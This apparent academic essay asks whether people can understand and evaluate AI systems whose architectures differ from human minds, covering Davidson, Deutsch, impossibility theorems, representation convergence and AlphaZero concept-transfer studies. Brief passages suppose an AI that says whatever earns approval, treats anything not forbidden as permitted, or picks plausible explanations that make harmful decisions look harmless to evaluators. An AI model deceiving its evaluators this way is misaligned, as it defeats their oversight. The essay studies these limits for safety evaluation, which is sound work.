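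Even if Davidson is right about language, he has not ruled out minds that we can't interpret. An engineer who watches a strange machine design better bridges than any human has excellent evidence that it processes information about loads and materials, even if she can't translate any of its internal states. Perhaps she shouldn't say that it has beliefs, but it would still take in information, reason and act, and she would still have to decide whether to use its bridges. Nagel would add that things can exist even if people can't recognise them.

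Davidson also thinks we can make sense of a partial breakdown in translation if it is local enough, because everything we do understand provides a background for it. In his example, a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its rear mast further back. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently and has made no mistake about the boat. We can work this out only by assuming that we agree with him about most other things. Davidson calls this assumption charity and thinks that no interpreter can do without it. But he denies that there is a sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs.

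Even a local failure of understanding could cause trouble. A system might use every word as its developers do except "permission", which it applies to anything nobody has explicitly forbidden. Conversations about other subjects would not reveal the difference. Davidson's method also starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, so a system that had learned to say whatever earned approval would give the interpreter misleading evidence.

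### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans can explain anything that can be explained. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says this can mean one of two things. If our brains lack only speed or memory, we can use computers to make up the difference, as people have long used pencil and paper. If they lack something that no machine could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the Greek gods.

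The first half of the argument relies on universality. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch says that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics, and he counts brains as universal in this sense.

The second half of Deutsch's argument needs more support. Electrons are beyond monkeys without being supernatural, and McGinn's point is that something ordinary could also be beyond us. Deutsch can reply that monkeys don't explain anything, while a creature that can explain anything at all can eventually explain everything. The disagreement is therefore about whether there is only one kind of explanation. Even if Deutsch has good evidence that other animals can't explain things, it doesn't show that humans can explain everything. One commenter on the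 quoted passages observes that humans couldn't check whether there is something they can't think of, because they would have to think of it to check.

When the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Deutsch for Conversations with Tyler (2021), Cowen said he would never understand the distribution of prime numbers, or even the market for copper. Deutsch answered that nobody fully understands anything. He claims only that the universe never stops us from understanding more.

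Deutsch also guesses that every genuine AI would be a person, by which he means a general-purpose explainer like us. He does not think that a chatbot becomes one by getting better at imitating people. He told Cowen that someone could write a book that says what a dog will do in each situation, but that the same chapter about humans would be blank because people do things that nobody can foresee. If he is right on both counts, a genuine AI's mind would not differ in kind from ours, but its behavior would be unpredictable, as ours is.

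### Following the steps

A person with enough paper and time can carry out any program by hand. To produce one token with a language model that has 70 billion weights, such as the largest Llama 2 model, a computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or about 140 billion operations. A person who did one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 44,000 years. The weights would fill 140 million pages if printed 500 to a page.

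A billion people could do the same work in under half an hour if they could divide it perfectly. They would then have the next token of the answer, perhaps half a word, but none of them could say why it was that token. More people or more time would produce more tokens but would not help explain them.

Deutsch described a similar case to Cowen, of gorillas that spend months learning, by copying, a sequence of hand movements for opening a difficult kind of nut. Some of them have an injury that disables the thumb and makes one of the movements pointless, but they still make it every time, apparently because they never knew what it was for. Deutsch therefore distinguishes carrying out a procedure from understanding it, and the calculation above doesn't refute him. But it does mean that universal computation supports his conclusion less than it first seems to, because if brains can run any program,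 it follows only that people can execute an artificial mind, and they might still be unable to explain it.

One commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a universal machine needs infinite memory, which no human has, so limited memory restricts which theories a person can entertain. Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. A third says the understanding may then belong to the person and her tools together. He says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing why he was doing it, but he couldn't have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it. It seems reasonable to say that people understand something through their tools if they can use the result to answer new questions and notice mistakes.

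The number of operations a program performs is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. Sorting a thousand numbers by insertion sort would take a person about two weeks of nonstop work at five seconds a comparison, but the method can be explained in one sentence. Whether people can understand a program in time depends on whether a short explanation exists and how quickly they can find it. Even if Deutsch's claim is true and people could eventually understand a given system, it puts no limit on how long that would take, so it is little help to an evaluator who has a month before the next version arrives.

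### A compact theory of intelligence

Evaluators would save a lot of time if one theory covered every architecture. The computer scientist John McCarthy expected human-level AI to require conceptual breakthroughs like those of Einstein and Maxwell, which suggests a theory as compact as those in physics. Others regard human intelligence as a collection of separate tools that evolution added one at a time. They disagree about how far efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, a question that Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) call the "intelligibility of intelligence" in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*

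Some mathematical results support the idea that intelligence rests on simple principles. One learning procedure, which fits in a hundred lines of code, will predict any source of data at least as well as any computable predictor, given unlimited computing power and enough data. But no real machine has unlimited computing power, and an efficient method might still need thousands of special tricks. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that one learner does better than another only if its guesses suit the world it is in. A general theory of intelligence would therefore also have to describe the regularities in the world that make general learning possible.

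The biological evidence is mixed too. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution could improve a mind by adding more of what was already there. Complex learning also evolved separately in primates, elephants, crows, parrots, and octopuses and their relatives. However, people see and navigate very well but struggle with long mental arithmetic, as we would expect if they were adapting specialised abilities to new purposes. Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakly favours intelligibility.

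They wrote before modern language models, which developers have improved across a huge range of tasks largely by making similar networks bigger and training them on more data. This is some further evidence for simple principles, but those may be principles of learning, since a simple training method can produce a network whose workings have no short description.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw this distinction in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. They think intelligence is understandable in principle, partly because claims that something is beyond scientific understanding have such a bad record. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought that living things required a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. This record may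 be a little misleading, since mysteries that people never solve can't appear among the successes. McGinn also rejects vitalism, but he thinks the case of life shows only that a natural explanation exists, not that humans can find it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from regularity is better. Bees have brains specialised for hives and can't build dams. If every human skill had needed its own evolved machinery in the same way, there might be no general principles to find. But roughly the same genes that let people chip handaxes also let them build nuclear reactors, which none of their ancestors had needed to do, so human intelligence must rely on something general. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people understand every relevant principle in the chess computer Deep Blue, because programmers wrote it by hand and anyone can inspect what each piece of code contributes. In *Is intelligence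 understandable in principle?*, they add that researchers have worked out how a small neural network does addition.

They are less sure about large language models. The mechanism behind a single behaviour might be spread over a thousand places in the network, so that no description of it could be both short and complete. They compare this to a burning log. Chemists understand fire, but nobody can predict which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float west.

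An evaluator may need to know details of a particular network that a general theory of intelligence does not cover. She might learn from such a theory what any good learner must do, at Marr's computational level, but not whether this network will obey an instruction to shut down. She would be better off with a system that people had designed from understood principles, as they designed Deep Blue. Such a system need not resemble a human brain, so AI could become easier to understand while moving away from the human architecture.

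Salamon and colleagues expect transparent and demonstrably safe AI designs if intelligence is highly intelligible. They also expect that superhuman AI would then be much better than humans at designing still more powerful AI, and that progress beyond the human level might be rather sudden. The discoveries that made it possible to explain a successor AI could therefore also leave people less time to explain it.

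## Mathematical arguments that advanced AI cannot be understood

McGinn and Deutsch both rely on general views about human minds that neither can prove. Several computer scientists have looked for mathematical proofs that people can't fully understand advanced AI. Most of their mathematics is sound, but its implications depend on what counts as understanding, and their definitions are usually much stricter than the everyday one.

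### Explanation as compression

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that advanced AI is both unexplainable and incomprehensible. Unexplainability means that, for some of a system's decisions, nobody can give an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for some decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. He exempts simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses.

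His example is a neural network that approves or refuses a loan based on a hundred facts about the applicant. Listing all hundred facts and every weight would be accurate but not much use to anyone. Naming only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

Yampolskiy uses a result about data compression to argue that this problem is sometimes unavoidable. He thinks a useful explanation has to be simpler than the complete model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, much as a lossless compression program shortens a file without losing information. But no such program can shorten every file. For example, there are 256 strings of eight binary digits and only 255 shorter strings, counting the empty one. A method that shortened all 256 would turn at least two of them into the same string, and nobody could tell which original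 it stood for. Most strings can hardly be shortened at all, since any one method can shorten fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length by ten digits or more.

It follows that no method can shorten every possible decision. But an AI's actual decisions may be far from arbitrary strings. Suppose each of the hundred facts about an applicant is a yes or a no. Then there are about 10³⁰ possible applicants, and a table of the network's decisions would need one binary digit for each. A network with 10,000 weights of 16 binary digits each generates the whole table from 160,000 digits, so the table is extremely compressible.

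The network itself may not have a shorter description, since its weights probably retain traces of their random starting values and of the examples that the developers happened to use. The counting argument can't settle this for a particular network. Even a short description might not help people understand the network. "The network that this program produces from these examples" identifies it exactly for someone who has both, but doesn't explain how it works. A good explanation can also be longer than what it explains, as when a textbook takes several pages to explain a one-line formula.

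An explanation of one decision doesn't have to describe the whole network either. Suppose the loan network adds up points and refuses anyone with a total below zero. Two facts about an applicant subtract 60 points, and the other 98 could add at most 40. The two facts explain the refusal with complete accuracy, because no change to the other 98 would have altered it. If the other 98 could add 80 points, the explanation would be approximate, but the bank could still estimate how often it would be wrong.

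Yampolskiy argues that understanding something differs greatly from almost understanding it. This seems too strict as a general rule, since the equation for a falling object explains a good deal even though it ignores air resistance. His argument is stronger where rare exceptions matter, because an explanation that fits 99.9% of a network's decisions might leave out the one phrase that makes the network misbehave.

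A dishonest system could also exploit approximate explanations. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sketches a proof that an evaluator without the full record of a computation can't tell which of several plausible explanations of a decision is true. A system that explains itself could therefore choose an explanation that makes a harmful decision look harmless.

An AI could be restricted to decisions that it can explain. Yampolskiy would discourage this because the system would no longer make the best decisions, which might itself be unsafe. But such a restriction is still possible, and a hospital might reasonably accept slightly worse advice if its doctors could check it.

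### Explanation as proof

In his argument for incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy treats an ideal explanation of an AI's decision as a proof that the decision is correct. For a chess program that sacrificed its queen, the proof might show that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Such proofs can be too long or complex for anyone to follow. He then matches decisions with statements about whole numbers, and explanations with proofs of those statements. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

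However, proving that a decision was right is different from explaining why the system made it. If a chess program gave away its queen because of a bug, nobody could prove that the move was good, but a programmer could explain why the program made it. Gödel's theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from working through a finished computation by hand, although doing this for a large language model would take far too long.

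Yampolskiy also predicts a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score compares a person with other people, so it doesn't measure how hard an idea is and has no clear meaning beyond the range of people tested.

In a later survey, Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic are more cautious. They list both unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proven, and note that the original argument assumes an explanation is a proof, defines understanding only vaguely, and leaves open how to measure accuracy.

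### Minds with more states than ours

Yampolskiy quotes his own earlier argument, which is based on the number of states a mind can be in. A human mind has finitely many possible states, and some possible minds have far more. By the pigeonhole principle, a human mind cannot match each state of such a mind to a different state of its own. He concludes that a human mind can never fully understand a mind with many more states.

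The argument works if understanding a mind means having a separate state of one's own for each of its states. People don't normally understand things this way. A child can understand a row of 300 light switches, even though it has about 10⁹⁰ possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adding switches until the row had more settings than a human brain has states would make it no harder to understand, because every switch works the same way.

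By the same standard, people could not fully understand anyone whose mind has as many states as their own without using their whole mind to do it. Even when a mind has too many states to memorise, their number doesn't make it hard to understand if people can find and use a pattern in them.

### What an agent cannot prove about itself

The most carefully proved result of this kind is the Comprehensibility Theorem, which Arthur Charlesworth published in a logic journal in 2006. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) explains it for AI researchers. The theorem concerns halting problems, which ask whether a given program will stop or run forever. These can be very difficult even for short programs. For example, a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one,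 but mathematicians needed over 350 years to prove that this program never stops.

The theorem is about an agent, A, and a piece of software, S. The agent can be a person, a group or a machine. The software tries to solve halting problems, but it may often be wrong and may sometimes give no answer. The theorem states that if A can correctly deduce certain properties of S, then A can correctly deduce that S lacks A's own capability for solving halting problems. To meet the condition, A must be able to give formal proofs of the following:

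- for every program, whether S gives a wrong answer about it;
- for every program, which answer S gives, if it gives one and a proof of this exists;
- that every answer S gives is an attempt to solve the halting problem it received;
- certain simple consequences of these facts and a stock of true axioms, using at most three more steps of the form "if *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*".

The proof adapts Alan Turing's argument that no program can solve every halting problem. Given S, we can build a program, which Charlesworth calls CheckMate, that runs S on the question of whether CheckMate itself halts and then does the opposite of S's answer. If S never answers, CheckMate waits forever. So S must either give a wrong answer about CheckMate or give none.

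Suppose A can prove the facts listed above. If S gives a wrong answer, A can prove which answer S gave and that it is wrong, so A can infer that the opposite answer is right. If A can prove that S gives no wrong answer, then S must give no answer at all, and CheckMate must run forever. Either way, A can solve a halting problem that S can't.

If S is a program that answers every halting problem exactly as A does, then S has A's capability, so A can't correctly deduce that S lacks it. A therefore can't meet all the conditions, which means it can't prove at least one fact of the listed kinds about a simulation of itself.

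Earlier attempts to apply Gödel's theorem to human minds had to assume that people reason without contradicting themselves. In an ordinary formal system, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, so the theorem no longer limits anything. But people make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and nobody pointed out the flaw for 11 years. Charlesworth's theorem avoids this difficulty because it requires A to be correct only in its proofs about S.

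Charlesworth gets from proofs to understanding by adding an assumption he calls Knuth's Thesis, that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He bases it on the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that a person "does not really understand something until after teaching it to a computer". If the thesis is true, no agent can fully understand itself in this deductive sense. If no program can accurately simulate the agent, the thesis rules out full understanding directly, and if one can, the theorem applies.

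Charlesworth does not take a position on the thesis, which sets a high standard for understanding. Doctors understand a good deal about how vaccines work, but most couldn't write an accurate simulation of the immune system.

Even assuming the thesis, the theorem doesn't imply that humans can't understand AI. Charlesworth says it appears to restrict only an agent's understanding of itself. It would apply directly to an AI system that reproduced all its human evaluators' answers, but not to one just because it worked differently from them. Yampolskiy cites the theorem to support the claim that advanced AI is incomprehensible, and infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself. But a system that can't prove everything about its own answers to halting problems might still explain why it refused someone a loan.

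A later result drops the requirement that the agent give proofs. For any agent, either no program can reproduce the agent's answers, or there is a particular halting problem that the agent can't answer correctly. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) applies this result to people. The result covers every person and every finite group of people, as well as a rock that never answers anything, which is one of Charlesworth's examples. It guarantees only one such problem for each agent, so it puts very little limit on what people can learn about machines.

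### More properties than descriptions

Mathematics might also show that a network has features people have no words for. Pierucci and colleagues define a property of a network as any set of its possible internal states, such as the set of states in which a certain unit's output is above 0.5. They first treat the number of possible states as infinite, as mathematicians often do, and show that there are more properties than finite descriptions.

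We can list every finite description, whether in words, symbols or computer code, in order of length. We can then number an endless sequence of different states and define a property that includes state 1 exactly when the first description doesn't, state 2 exactly when the second description doesn't, and so on. This property differs from every description on the list in at least one state, so no finite description fits it. The argument is a version of Georg Cantor's proof that any set has more subsets than members.

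A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, *N*, and 2ᴺ properties. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. Every property of such a network has a finite description, because we can mark each state as in or out, but most properties have no description much shorter than that. In the ten-unit example, marking every state takes 1,024 binary digits, and descriptions of up to 1,000 digits can cover fewer than one property in eight million. Yampolskiy applies the same counting argument to decisions instead of properties.

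Pierucci and colleagues concede that most of these properties have no significance for the network and may be arbitrary divisions of its states, accidental correlations or noise. A property matters to their project only if it belongs to a representation, an internal state that reliably tracks some distinction and that the network uses in its computation. They accept that the counting argument can't show whether a trained network has any representations that humans can't put into words.

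The argument can't apply to any property a network uses. If part of a network responds to a property, that part's weights and connections are a finite description of the property. No computer program could detect the indescribable properties. A kitchen scale with a needle also has indescribable properties if we treat the needle's position as continuous, since there are more sets of positions than descriptions, but people can still understand the scale.

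A more worrying possibility is that researchers could locate a representation, measure it and show how it affects the network's behaviour without being able to say what it means. They can't rule this out by pointing to the weights or establish it by counting, so they would have to look for examples.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

The most recent theorem concerns what people can expect of an AI system that they trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider systems that either solve a problem or answer "don't know". Their result depends on three strict definitions:

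- A system is **accurate** if it never makes a false claim.
- A group of people **trusts** a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

One paper proves that a system which is accurate and trusted can't have human-level reasoning. Its main example is deciding whether a program always halts, meaning that it halts on every input. For a given AI system, the paper constructs a program, named after Gödel, that takes as inputs another program, P, and a supposed record of the AI system examining P. The Gödel program checks the record step by step. If it is a genuine record in which the system concludes that P always halts, the Gödel program runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise,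 it stops immediately.

If the AI system is accurate, the Gödel program always halts, because it runs P only after the system has correctly certified that P halts. But the system can never certify the Gödel program. If it did, someone could give the program a copy of itself and the record of that certification, and the program would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible. An accurate system therefore has to answer "don't know", while people who assume it is accurate have a short proof that the program halts.

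This proof requires people to assume that they can trust the system, because otherwise they have no guarantee that P halts. That assumption could be mistaken, and the theorem provides no way to check it. The system can't safely make the same assumption about itself, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb places a related limit on what formal systems can prove about the reliability of their own proofs.

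Training the system to recognise this program would not solve the problem, since the improved system would have a new Gödel program. A similar result holds if the system only has to be calibrated, so that its probabilities roughly match how often programs halt. The result also has a version with a time limit. For any number of steps, T, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't halt within T steps, but an accurate system that uses slightly fewer than T steps has to answer "don't know".

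A trustworthy AI need not be generally worse at reasoning than people. Under the third definition, one specially constructed problem is enough to disqualify a system that outperforms humans on every other problem. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they don't claim that human reasoning is superior. The proof requires only that the system be a program, so if a program could reproduce a careful mathematician's answers, her colleagues could construct a problem that they could solve and she couldn't.

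The theorem also doesn't show that people can't understand the system. If anything, it shows that they can sometimes prove a fact about a complicated system without understanding how it works, as long as they know it has one important property.

### What the results rule out

These theorems rule out several kinds of perfection. No method can give a shorter exact account of every possible decision, or a short description of every property of a network's states. No agent can prove everything about the correctness of a program that gives the same answers as the agent. No system can be at once always accurate, trusted to be always accurate, and able to solve every problem that the people who trust it can provably solve.

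None of these results depends on whether two minds share an architecture, so they don't support premise 2 of the argument against evaluation. Two people with the same kind of brain can't compress every possible decision or describe every property of each other's brain states either, but they often understand each other well enough to work together.

An evaluator's method has to work only for the successors she is offered, not for every possible one. Rice's theorem rules out a program that can always decide whether another program has a given property of behaviour, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't know". She could reject any successor that gets this answer, though she would also reject some good ones, perhaps including a successor that consults a copy of the evaluating program, much as the Gödel program relies on the system it defeats. How often this would happen depends on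 which successors real systems propose, and cannot be derived from these theorems.

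## Whether different architectures arrive at the same concepts

Under Premise 2, the human model is reliable only where two minds share an architecture. But a mind's concepts also depend on the world it deals with. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved eyes separately, and both ended up with a lens that focuses light, because light behaves the same way for both. If dealing with the same world leads very different minds to the same concepts, an evaluator could use her own concepts to interpret a system that works nothing like her own mind.

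### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, are enough to predict almost all of its effects on its surroundings. Wentworth proposes that most of the world is like this, so that a short summary of a thing contains nearly all the information about it that matters at a distance. He also proposes that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these include people's everyday concepts.

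One difficulty is that the details worth keeping depend on what a mind can sense and what it wants. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that guide bees to nectar, and people had no concept of these markings until they could photograph them. But people eventually discovered them, which is roughly what Wentworth would expect.

The hypothesis is also more convincing for trees than for permission. A tree is a compact, lasting object whether or not anyone observes it, but permission depends on human customs. A machine that works with people has some reason to learn those customs, but it might manage with a cruder concept of permission. An evaluator would probably care more about concepts like permission than about trees.

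### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a cat asleep on a sofa and the sentence "a cat is asleep on the sofa" are like two shadows of the same scene, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text may both learn to represent that scene in similar ways. Huh and colleagues expect larger models and more varied data and tasks to increase this convergence.

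To test whether different architectures arrive at the same concepts, researchers need to measure how similar two networks' internal representations are. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, but one network's lists may have 768 numbers and another's 4,096, and the third number in one need not correspond to the third in the other. Researchers therefore give the networks matching inputs, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other, and compare which items produce similar lists within each network.

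One measure, mutual *k*-nearest neighbours, uses only each item's closest neighbours. Suppose *k* is 10 and one photograph shows a beagle. The researchers find the ten photographs whose lists are closest to the beagle's in the vision network, and the ten captions whose lists are closest to the beagle caption's in the language model. If four of those captions belong to photographs among the ten, the beagle scores 0.4. The overall score is the average across all items.

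Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes account of every pair of items. Let *X* be a table of one network's lists, with one row for each item, and let *Y* be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, the simplest version is

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two networks arrange all the items in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

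These scores can be high even when the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. The first is width, which is how many numbers each list contains. If two networks each produced 100 random numbers per item for 1,000 items, their CKA score would be about 0.09. With 1,000 random numbers per item, it would be about 0.5. Nearest-neighbour scores hardly have this problem, because the score expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* items, whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,000 items, that is about 0.01.

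The second reason is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so a high score by chance is more likely. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so they could appear to converge even if they didn't.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired photographs with the wrong captions at random, calculated the score, and repeated this many times to see how high it could get by chance. They set any real score below a threshold near the top of these chance scores to zero and rescaled the rest so that perfect agreement still scored 1. When a reported score came from the best of many layer pairs, they also took the best pair after each shuffle.

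After this correction, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. The networks were still significantly similar in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods.

Researchers still disagree about how far networks converge, and on what. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement about relations between items extends to the global structure that links them all, but that convergence weakens at both scales when the test requires distances to match more exactly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for choosing the best-matching pair of layers may itself have removed the global trend, so global convergence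 remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to.

Even the weaker finding is useful, because it means that different networks sort things in partly similar ways. But an evaluator usually needs to know which cases a system counts as examples of a concept. Two networks could both represent a borrowed password as most similar to a shared key, while only one classifies using it as breaking in. People also took most of the photographs and wrote most of the text used to train the networks, so the networks may be converging on how people describe the world as much as on the world itself.

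### Shared, familiar and learnable concepts

Pierucci and colleagues point out that even if two machines converge on the same concept, people may not have it. For example, two electronic noses, which identify vapours using an array of gas sensors, might both learn to distinguish two odours that smell identical to people.

People who lack a concept may still be able to learn it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*. English speakers normally call both blue, but they easily understand the difference once somebody points it out.

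As AI becomes more capable, machines could become more like each other and less like people. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) accept that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but they expect it to widen once machines do things that people don't know how to do. Their example is the 37th move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues think it may have come from a general concept that people still don't understand.

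Board games are a good place to look for such concepts, because a program can learn to play without human examples. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could still calculate many human chess concepts accurately from its network's internal activity. This is better evidence for natural abstractions than the comparisons of photographs and captions, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy. However, AlphaZero was solving the same problem as human players under the same rules, whereas a system used outside games might be solving a different one.

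### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts that AlphaZero uses but people don't, and to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that

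*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Here *z*⁺ is the network's internal state in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ is its state in a worse one, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If AlphaZero prefers a continuation because it contains more of something, such as active pieces, *v* should measure that something. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also kept as many weights as possible at zero, so that *v* would not include anything irrelevant.

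This produced many candidates, some of which were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another program learn it?** The researchers chose an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
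- **Is it missing from human games?** The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and the same number from AlphaZero's own games. In one late layer, the states from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. A concept passed only if the researchers could always rebuild it more accurately from the AlphaZero directions than from the same number of human ones. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

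The second filter measures what people play, which can differ from what they know. A grandmaster might understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game.

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved these puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. They never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

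| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.)

Altogether, the players' correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for these results. The gain still looks real, but the estimate is much less precise than the paper suggests.

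The cause of the gain is harder to establish. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's moves in between, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves, although they think this is less likely with people who look for unobvious ideas all the time. They call the study a proof of concept. But the study may also have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that players in the final stage often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

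One of the concepts was to provoke a small weakness to prepare a surprising sacrifice. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king slightly exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster at first solved none of the four puzzles for this concept, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's play.

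Another concept involved gaining space on the board while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later one rejected the correct pawn move because the opponent could keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that people, unlike AlphaZero, give fixed priority to certain principles, such as protecting the king.

The researchers could describe these ideas only loosely, and they admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero's moves somewhat better, though no one could state the concepts exactly. This suggests that even the best players can learn something from a mind that taught itself. But the researchers had first filtered out any concept that another program couldn't learn from examples, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge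 people could learn.

### Xeno-representations

A network might also use concepts that people can't learn or describe. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a language model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. Counting possible properties can't settle whether any xeno-representations exist, so they propose looking for them by experiment.

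They imagine part of a network that responds to a misleading promise, a musical phrase that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that reverses the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes a program's result. A person might say that all of these overturn an expectation. But the network might be responding to something more specific that includes these cases and excludes many other surprises.

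Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for finding a xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined range of situations.
2. Changing the structure changes what the network computes or does.
3. Attempts to say what it means give weak or inconsistent answers, while the structure itself stays stable.

For the second criterion, researchers might strengthen a pattern of activity and see whether the model plans differently. They would have to test random changes of the same size for comparison, since almost any large disturbance will affect a network's behaviour. The effect should also reappear in new data, because someone who tries thousands of patterns will by chance find a few that seem to matter.

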